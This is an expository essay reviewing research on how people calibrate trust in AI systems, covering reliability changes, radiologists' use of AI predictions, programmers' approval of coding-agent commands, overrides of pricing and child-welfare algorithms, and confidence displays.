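Dreyfuss and Raux studied one subject at a time. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalize across 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral judgment. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and then gave their estimate again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change seemed likely, and collected 18,972 responses.

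Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which answers would change people's estimates. It predicted a change after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This fits the idea that easy failures are informative and easy successes are not, though the researchers caution that such interpretations do not always hold.

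Generalizing in this way can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose a user has ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. One model can do only arithmetic, and she learns to use it only for that, so she gets ten right answers. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. She sees it succeed at the hardest questions and gives it all 30, so she gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she would have been better off with the first model.

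Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can do worse when the stakes are high, because people become too confident in them. Their evidence is thin. They scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' answers. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, and last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. At that weight, the score mostly measures how much people would trust the answers a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score implies that people would give its wrong answers about a 62 percent chance of being right, compared with 61 percent for the best-scoring model. The scaling also means that a model's score does not improve just because it makes fewer mistakes. GPT-4's errors were perhaps slightly harder to foresee, but that does not mean people would have encountered more of them.

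### Whether human difficulty predicts the failures of newer models

The language models in these two studies are all old, and they differed in how closely their accuracy tracked what people find difficult. In a check by Dreyfuss and Raux, GPT-4 solved about 98 percent of the easiest mathematics problems and did only slightly worse on harder ones. The accuracy of Google's Bard fell by about 3 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty for people. A user who assumed that AI struggles with the same problems as people would therefore have been wrong about GPT-4 and partly right about Bard.

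Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that how hard a task is for people is a useful but weak guide to how hard it is for AI. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language and found an average rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores, with 0.47 for GPT-5. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.52 means that the harder of two tasks for people is also the harder one for the model about two times in three. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

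Whether models fail where people do depends on the kind of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing code. Models trained to reason tended to fail where people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, but models specialized for coding or for following instructions showed almost no correlation.

Other studies show a clear mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 83 percent of people found the word "loll" in word puzzles, while models missed it 98 percent of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that agreement between human graders on children's short answers did not predict how well a model would grade them, although graders may disagree because a question is vague rather than hard.

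There is also no clear trend towards human-like failures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted from a model's internal activity, before it answered, which problems it would get wrong. The longer the model reasoned, the less these predictions resembled what students find hard.

### When inferring from difficulty is sensible

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A typical user knows almost nothing about how an AI works but a lot about which tasks people find hard. If human difficulty is even a rough guide to AI performance, she can learn about many tasks from a single result, much as she would with a hierarchical prior. A user who ignores difficulty and learns about each kind of task separately avoids false generalizations, but she needs many more results and may miss out on a good tool in the meantime.

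A careful user would still consider that difficulty for humans may not predict difficulty for the AI, and a mistake on an easy problem is evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the user from the earlier example thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI follows the human pattern. If the AI does not follow that pattern, it performs equally well on easy and hard problems, and a strong AI solves 77.5 percent of them and a weak one 47.5 percent. Her starting estimate for a hard problem is 51 percent. An easy failure lowers the chance she gives to the AI following the human pattern from 50 to 29 percent, but lowers her estimate for a hard problem only to 48 percent. A hard failure instead lowers that estimate to 42 percent. Her estimate for hard problems therefore falls more after a hard failure than after an easy one, the reverse of what projection predicts.

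With these numbers, the easy failure would count for more only if she had been at least 86 percent sure of the human pattern beforehand. In the mathematics test, participants also judged a hard problem, and they lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed an easy one. Most seem to have assumed that the problems they found hard were also hard for ChatGPT.

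## Experiments in which the system's reliability changes

Users who have learned where an AI fails can use that knowledge only while it keeps failing in the same kinds of cases. When developers change a system, its users may not notice. In one experiment, participants' trust in an automated aid fell even as its accuracy rose from chance to perfect over 300 trials. In another, users scored lower after a switch to a more accurate model, because it made new errors in cases where they had learned to trust the AI. Most of these studies are earlier ones of simple systems that gave a one-word recommendation or a single number, and researchers have barely begun to study the problem in language models.

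### An aid that became perfect

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked 98 people whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The ratio was 51 to 49, and each image stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds. Before each image, an automated aid recommended an answer. Participants played a geologist testing soil and moved to a new site after every 50 trials. For 53 participants, the aid's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points at each new site, from 50 to 100 percent. For the other 45, it fell from 100 to 50 percent. Every ten trials, participants in both groups rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system" from 0 to 100. They never learned whether an answer was right.

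Trust in the worsening aid started higher and fell after a delay. Trust in the improving aid fell too, and it did not recover even when every recommendation was right.

In a second experiment, with 49 people, the aid started out 70 percent reliable and was perfect from the fourth site onwards. This time trust rose until the fourth site and then leveled off. The researchers conclude that an aid should be about 70 percent reliable before people start using it. I would not put much weight on that threshold, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two starting levels. Also, at the first site people trusted the 70 percent aid less than the earlier group had trusted the 50 percent one, which is odd if a bad first impression held the earlier group back.

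On a Dalhousie University blog, the researchers suggest that people stopped checking an aid they had dismissed and, without feedback, could not tell that it was improving. How often the aid agreed with them would have been a poor substitute for feedback. For example, a participant might be right 65 percent of the time but think she is right 80 percent of the time. A perfect aid would agree with her on only 65 percent of images, so she would infer that it is 75 percent accurate. If her initial estimate was higher, she could keep lowering it even though the aid made no mistakes.

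### The same task with feedback

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the design with 80 people who answered before they saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid worsened. When the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer slightly more often as it improved and slightly less often as it worsened. These two trends clearly differed from each other, but neither clearly differed from zero.

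Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, showed 80 participants the right answer after every trial, but trust still did not follow reliability. People whose aid started out reliable trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even at the end, when their aid was right half the time and the other group's was always right.

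No standard learning rule produces this. If users counted every outcome equally, the two groups should end up with the same opinion, because the improving aid's overall record rises from 50 to 75 percent and the worsening aid's falls from 100 to 75 percent. Users who discount old outcomes should end up preferring the aid that improved. The participants seem to have kept their first impression. But the statistical test appears to treat each person's six blocks as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is, and some participants may have stopped thinking about a question they had to answer 30 times.

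Participants scored higher when the aid was more accurate, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that they kept relying on it, perhaps complacently. Scores could rise even if nobody noticed the change in accuracy. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time alone, and who switches to the aid's answer in 40 percent of disagreements whatever its record, will be right 59 percent of the time when the aid is at chance and 79 percent when it is perfect. Participants could also switch more often without learning anything about the aid. When it is perfect, they disagree with it only on images they got wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers.

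A sudden collapse in reliability is easier to detect. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed a chess study in which the AI's advice got sharply worse partway through. The share of good final moves fell from 70 to 21 percent, then recovered to 33 percent five trials later. Only 8 percent of players got back to nine-tenths of their earlier level. That figure may understate how well people adapted, because their earlier level depended on good advice. A weak player who ignored the AI from its first bad suggestion could still have fallen short.

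### When a better model lowers the score

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 percent accurate, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because she still trusts the system on these patients, she now accepts mistakes that she used to avoid.

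The test was a game in which players decide whether objects are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earns 4 cents if it is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong. A player can instead pick "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Marvin starts out right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every answer earns zero on average. To make money, players have to learn which objects Marvin gets wrong, such as blue squares, and pick "compute" for those.

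Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares and that Marvin gets exactly those wrong. Suppose also that a player has learned to work out the answer herself for blue squares and accept Marvin's answer for the rest. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. The table shows her earnings per 100 objects, depending on which objects Marvin now gets wrong.

| Marvin's errors | With her old habits | After relearning |
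|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 20 blue squares | $3.20 | – |
| After: 15 of the 20 blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| After: 15 red circles, no blue squares | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the last row, she still computes the blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts 80 other objects, of which 15 are wrong. She earns 65 × $0.04 and loses 15 × $0.16, for a net of $0.20. Both updates make Marvin equally accurate, but this one eliminates nearly all her earnings until she notices.

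The experiment had the same structure. Players judged 150 objects, and the update from 80 to 85 percent accuracy came after the 75th. An update that only removed errors improved scores. An update that introduced new errors left players worse off than no update, although their performance stabilized again as they learned the new pattern.

The harm from such an update depends on how long people keep using the system. In the example, the player loses 3 cents per object while her habits are out of date and gains 0.2 cents per object afterwards. If she needs 20 objects to relearn, she has to judge another 300 to break even. With only 75 objects left, she would have had to relearn within five objects to break even. The experiment shows a real cost of disruption, but it was too short for a modest gain in accuracy to make up for it.

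Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. In the last row of the table, that is 65 out of 80, or 81 percent. Real classifiers were less compatible. When the researchers retrained models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the new models were more accurate overall but also got right only 40 to 76 percent of what the old models had got right. Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty in training for errors on examples that the old model got right. Up to a point, this reduces accuracy only slightly.

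### Showing people that a system learns

Participants in the forecasting experiments thought that people learn from mistakes and models do not. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested whether visible learning would make people more forgiving. Their 452 participants forecast the number of calls to a call center, with eight practice rounds and a final round for money. Some saw an adviser's forecasts during practice, and the researchers described the adviser as either an industry expert or prediction software. One version of the adviser missed by about 5.5 percent throughout. The other missed by 12 percent at first and improved to 4.5 percent. Both had the same error in the last practice round. These are the average weights on advice in the final round:

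| What people had seen of the adviser | Expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Eight forecasts, no improvement | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Eight forecasts, steady improvement | 0.55 | 0.64 |

People gave the software much less weight after watching it make errors without improving. They gave it more weight if it had improved, even though the improving version had the larger average error. The gap between expert and software in the middle row was only marginally significant. The researchers kept weights below 0 and above 1, so a few extreme answers could have shifted these averages.

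Visible learning, which Berger and colleagues present as a remedy for algorithm aversion, may simply have given people good evidence that the software had improved. In a pretest, people's own forecasts missed by 5.5 percent on average. If errors are independent, an equally accurate adviser should get a weight of 0.5, and one whose error has fallen to 4.5 percent should get about 0.6. People gave the software weights of 0.40 and 0.64, not far from these benchmarks. The group furthest from them had not seen the software perform and gave it 0.75.

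*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 905 people on tattoo design, law, logistics and sales. Participants preferred humans to AI, but this preference shrank when both the humans and the AI showed improvement. The researchers suggest that emphasizing improvement could increase acceptance of AI.

A message that a system "keeps learning" could lead people to see improvement that hasn't happened. In two experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants thought that a system had become more accurate by the last round when it had not. This held for both crowd workers and computer science students, so it probably wasn't specific to one group. Berger and colleagues showed people real improvement and did not test what happens when people are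 told that a system is improving but it isn't.

### Language models that change under their users

There is little direct evidence on language models. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that unexplained updates cause the most trouble for users who already know a system and are confident in it, because these users have the most to unlearn. This is consistent with the results of the game with Marvin, but the paper does not test the claim on chatbot users.

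According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), chat logs show that people settle on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions, while they go on bringing new tasks at a steady rate. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may have prompted some of them to experiment again. Phrasing doesn't measure trust, though, because someone can keep wording requests the same way while coming to trust the answers more or less.

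*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the version available when people wrote them. It does not follow individuals from one version to the next, so a drop in ratings could come from a change in who was writing reviews. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), ten people kept four-day diaries about using several AI models. The study was too short to observe how they respond to major releases or to models getting worse, and it leaves this for future work.

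When Biswas and colleagues studied an AI whose reliability stayed constant, two-thirds of the accuracy estimates they collected did not change after an outcome. People who seldom revise their estimates while a system stays the same are unlikely to revise them promptly when it changes.

### What a notice of change would have to contain

Users can keep judging a system by its old results after it has improved or become worse. Suppose a user is right 75 percent of the time and thinks, after 40 outcomes, that the AI is right 60 percent of the time. A new version is right 90 percent of the time. If she counts every outcome equally, she needs about 40 new results before her estimate of the AI reaches 75 percent. If her estimate is instead 90 percent and the new version is right 60 percent of the time, she also needs about 40 new results before it falls to 75 percent. If she delegates to the AI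 during that time, she gets about six fewer right answers than she would on her own.

Telling her that the model has been replaced could help in both cases. If the news leads her to treat her old record as worth four outcomes instead of 40, she needs only about four new results. The notice can leave out whether the new version is better or worse, but she still has to see how it performs.

Someone who has given up on the system is no longer trying it, so she needs a reason to go back, such as before-and-after results on the kind of task where it failed her. A rerun of the one question it got wrong would be weaker evidence, since the developer may have fixed only that question. Someone who trusts the system needs to know which kinds of task it used to get right and now gets wrong. This matters most if she has stopped checking its work, as when a programmer approves changes without reading them.

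An overall accuracy figure doesn't show users when to rely on the system. If players learned only that Marvin was now 85 percent accurate and started accepting all its advice, they would earn $1.00 per 100 objects. If they learned that its errors had moved from blue squares to red circles, they could immediately earn $3.40. Real changes are rarely this simple. Bansal and colleagues warn that developers may update systems too often for users to keep retraining, and that the changes often can't be summarized in terms people can understand.

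No experiment seems to have compared people who were notified of a change in a system's reliability with people who were not. Rittenberg and colleagues came closest, though unintentionally. They told participants that the aid's accuracy could vary between sites and announced each move to a new site, yet trust in the improving aid kept falling. But every participant received the warning, and it did not indicate whether accuracy would rise or fall.

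Messages about uncertainty, another kind of notice, had little effect in *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that tracks people's trust alongside a measure of how trustworthy the system is. When people trusted the system too much, these messages alone left their trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. A notice about where errors had moved might work better. Researchers could test this cheaply in the game with Marvin by giving every player the same disruptive update and randomly varying what they are told: nothing, that Marvin has changed, its new accuracy, or where it now makes errors.

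## Evidence from professionals and deployed systems

Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions moved their own assessments towards them but did not become more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They gave the predictions too little weight and counted some evidence twice. As programmers gain experience with a coding agent, they more often let it act without asking for permission, and they rarely reject the actions they do review. Unlike most participants in the earlier experiments, these people are using AI for the kind of work they normally do. But records of everyday work seldom show whether a change in reliance came from learning, or whether the output people accepted was right.

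### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various findings, such as a cloudy area in the lungs, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray.

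The researchers used three designs to compare readings with and without the AI. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 different cases, 15 under each of the four combinations of information. Another 33 each read 60 cases four times, once under each combination, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 each read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

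Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every patient. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50 percent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could share a mistake. The main results still held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

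The AI ranked patients by risk more accurately than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' probability estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their average error did not change significantly. Clinical history reduced their error by 4 percent, so they could benefit from extra information.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, but less accurate when the prediction was uncertain. A rational user who understood the AI would never do worse on average after seeing an uncertain prediction, because she could ignore it.

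### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian who correctly combines the radiologist's own reading with the AI's. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. The data came from the two designs in which the same person read the same X-ray with and without the AI. The model's prediction is the benchmark for what the radiologist should have said given both sets of probabilities.

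They then described what the radiologists actually said with a formula for odds, where odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after seeing the AI = L^b × (odds from own reading)^d.

L is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, meaning how many times more likely that prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. A Bayesian has b = d = 1 and works out L given what she has already seen in the X-ray. The radiologists had an estimated b of 0.26 and d of 0.88, so a prediction that should have multiplied their odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

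The AI sometimes made radiologists worse because they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, when both come from the same image. Underweighting the AI can't explain this harm. A radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight still moves towards the estimate Bayes' rule gives, though not far enough, so if she changes her decision, Bayes' rule would also require the change.

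Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 30 percent, then sees that the AI's estimate is also 30 percent. Taken alone, the AI's estimate raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, so L is about 3.9. If that estimate is based on something unrelated to what she saw, she should go up to 62 percent. If it is based on the same faint shadow she saw, she should stay at 30. With the estimated weights, she goes to 40 percent in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

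Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight. The table shows how seeing the prediction changed the average error in each group. The overall average error was 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
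| Moves her the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by each group's share, these changes add up to almost zero. The fitted formula predicts smaller changes of −0.018, +0.001 and +0.023, so it explains about half of the harm in the last group and hardly any in the largest one. Some of the remainder may be noise, because the researchers sorted the readings partly by radiologists' assessments without the AI, and a second reading of the same X-ray would differ somewhat anyway. The evidence for harm from uncertain predictions is firmer, because the researchers could show it by sorting cases only by the AI's predictions.

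The weight of 0.26 also depends on the model. Two versions that allowed for overlap between the readings gave 0.25 and 0.53, though both fitted the data much worse. All versions assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. The paper also considers fear of liability, which might make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. This can't fully explain the results, because radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

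These errors are typical of the group, but about 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If missing a finding is serious enough, their best policy for cloudy areas in the lungs has a radiologist read 51 percent of cases, usually without the AI. This policy suits the habits they measured and an AI that gives only a number, but it might not suit a system that can show what its prediction is based on.

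The experiment shows how professionals combine two opinions, but not how they learn from experience. The radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and seen 50 examples of its output. The researchers leave the question of whether training or practice would help to later work. Feedback helped people tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one, but radiologists will often lack feedback because many of the conditions they look for have no definitive test.

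### Coding agents: more freedom and more interruptions

Programmers use coding agents for months, so it is possible to see how their reliance changes. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default in early 2026, it asked permission before each action, but users could have all actions approved automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, compared with over 40 percent among people with around 750 sessions.

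Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, with beginners approving each step beforehand and seldom needing to interrupt, and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

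This is plausible, but the switch to automatic approval probably can't account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose the interruption rate for each type of session stayed constant, and only the share of automatic sessions grew, from 20 to 40 percent. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent, users would have to interrupt about 21 percent of turns in automatic sessions and only 1 percent in manual ones. More likely, experienced users also monitor more actively or give the agent harder tasks.

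Users also interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7 percent they had enough help to continue by themselves. A rising interruption rate is evidence that experienced users are still paying attention, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

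### Approving a dangerous command

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone does not establish this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if one command in a thousand were dangerous and there were no other reason to refuse.

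Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent proposes before starting work. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and a user may reject a good one because she wants something else. In about 400,000 sessions analyzed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it. They may therefore see commands as the agent's responsibility.

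Planting an error is a better test of vigilance. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

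The decline looks like fatigue or habit. Learning that the commands are safe is an unlikely explanation for so steep a fall, at least in a reviewer who has something to lose. Suppose reading a request properly takes ten seconds and a destructive command would destroy ten hours of her work. Reading is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 in 3,600. Fifty harmless requests are far too few to show that the chance is lower than that, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a danger rate of up to about 6 percent. If she had already seen thousands of harmless requests, another 50 should barely affect how carefully she reads.

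The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so an accident would not have harmed their own work. Some may have discovered during the session that nothing depended on their answers. A programmer with a live database might read commands more carefully, so 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous commands that users catch in real work.

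Another weakness of the comparison between early and late requests is that it compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests, vigilance would seem to decline even if no individual tester became less vigilant. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

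Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual review works badly, because it sells Claude Code and customers can leave it running for longer if it asks for fewer approvals. It published these figures when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals by default on several paid plans. This motive doesn't make the counts wrong, but an outside group should repeat the test with people working on their own projects.

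### What usage data cannot separate

The rise in automatic approval with experience could come from people learning that the agent is reliable, or from cautious users leaving. Suppose one in five new users always approves automatically, the rest never do, and none of them ever changes. If all have the same number of sessions at first, the average is 20 percent. If two-thirds of the cautious users then leave and everyone else stays, the average rises to 43 percent.

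Selection of this kind could well affect Anthropic's February figures, which cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic published the figures five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from the typical new user from the start, in their work and in how much risk they accept.

The agent was also improving. A user's 700th session probably used a better model than her tenth, so she would approve more over time even if she learned nothing from past sessions but judged each new version correctly. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues that better models don't fully explain the growing autonomy, because the length of the agent's longest turns rose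 smoothly rather than jumping with each release. But the product changed daily, and people may take up harder tasks gradually after a release, so a smooth rise is weak evidence that trust was growing.

The tasks also changed. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated market value of the work in an average session rose by 27 percent. Users who seemed to know more about their task also got more work from each instruction. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices. A user might therefore delegate more because she has become better at explaining what she wants, even if her opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

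People may turn off permission requests because they are tired of them, or because they have learned to trust that the requests are nearly always harmless. The interruption rate helps a little to distinguish the two, because users who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. But it is also an average over many people, so some could be watching more closely while others have stopped looking.

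Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as gradual, "suggesting a steady accumulation of trust". But an average can rise gradually even when individuals change abruptly, as in the delegation example. Automatic approval depends partly on settings, so a programmer may turn it on once, after a good week or a frustrating afternoon, and leave it on for months.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare people with different amounts of experience who use the same model on similar tasks. They could occasionally ask users how likely the next action is to be right, which would show whether users' beliefs had changed along with their settings. They could measure fatigue by planting a harmless test command after a randomly chosen number of requests. These methods still wouldn't show whether the work people accepted was good. Anthropic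 can see whether tests pass and whether users save the code, but not what happens to the code afterwards.

### Overrides whose results are known

In a few workplaces, researchers have checked what happened when professionals overruled an algorithm. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It marked the riskiest as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one of these uninvestigated.

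The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused errors in some of the data used to calculate the scores. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest.

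Later decisions suggest that the workers had good reasons. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency decided to provide services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. However, these figures cover only families that the workers chose to investigate, so they would not include any reports the workers wrongly dismissed.

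The workers could do this without learning how reliable the algorithm was, because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves to judge each case separately. Even workers who never looked at the score would have investigated fewer of the wrongly flagged cases, because those cases were actually less alarming. The best evidence that the workers used the algorithm is that they investigated 71 percent of cases in its mandatory range after the county introduced it, up from 58 percent before.

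Among cases that should have been mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, so it is unclear how the score could have raised the rate from 58 to 71 percent. The new tool may have made workers study the records more carefully, or there may have been too few badly understated scores to reveal an effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned to assess cases before they had the algorithm. People who have always had a score might be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

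A company can test overrides more directly by blocking some of them at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando's algorithm sets discounts for each country. Managers who specialize in a type of clothing can override it, but only to lower prices, and they must apply the same discount in every country. The managers may know about a new fashion that the algorithm has missed, but they may also be overconfident, and one discount is unlikely to suit every country.

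The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries over 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' overrides that ranked lowest in a forecast of profit margins. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30 percent and reduced sales by 65 percent, but increased profit by 237 percent. The profit increase is less impressive than it looks, because some of these products lost money with the overrides in place while others made money. Total profit was therefore probably close to zero, and any gain would be large in percentage terms.

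The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Blocking reduced revenue by 38 percent among the products that managers had tried to reprice, and had no clear effect on their profit. This average again combined good and bad overrides. Blocking the better-ranked half lowered profit, so in those cases the managers had known something useful. Blocking the lower-ranked half seemed to raise profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the difference could have been due to chance.

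Managers sometimes cut prices to clear slow-selling stock, and a two-week experiment may measure the lost margin but not the savings at the end of the season. Still, other evidence also suggests that the value of an override depends on what the person knows. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that managers at a car-parts retailer reduced profit overall when they overruled a decision tool. They did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

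The Zalando managers may not learn from experience which of their overrides are bad. If blocking the poorer overrides cuts sales by 65 percent, making them nearly triples sales. A manager who lowers a price and watches the product sell has apparent proof that the algorithm was wrong, but never sees the profit the product would have made at the higher price.

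## Interface experiments: showing accuracy, confidence and uncertainty

An interface can tell users how often an AI is right on average, how likely a particular output is to be right, or that the AI is "not sure". An average can help people decide whether to use a system, but they need information about the particular output to decide which answers to reject. In most experiments, people respond to these disclosures, but their decisions improve less often. Decisions sometimes fail to improve because the warnings appear on correct outputs instead of incorrect ones, or because people have no better answer of their own.

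### What an average leaves out

Suppose Maria has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions and would get 70 right on her own. The AI gets 80 right, but she thinks it is right only 60 percent of the time, so she ignores it. If the interface tells her the AI's true accuracy, she should accept all of its answers. She would then get 80 right, but she would also accept the AI's 20 wrong answers.

Now suppose the interface also shows a confidence score, which is 96 percent for half of the answers and 64 percent for the other half. If the scores are correct, Maria should accept the 50 high-confidence answers, of which 48 are right, and answer the other 50 questions herself, getting 35 right. The table compares this display with others, assuming that she believes what each one shows.

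| What the screen shows | What Maria does | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answers everything herself | 70 |
| Average accuracy of 80% | Accepts everything | 80 |
| Correct scores of 96% and 64% | Accepts half, answers half | 83 |
| Inflated scores of 99% and 85% | Accepts everything | 80 |
| Scores of 96% and 64%, assigned at random | Accepts half, answers half | 75 |

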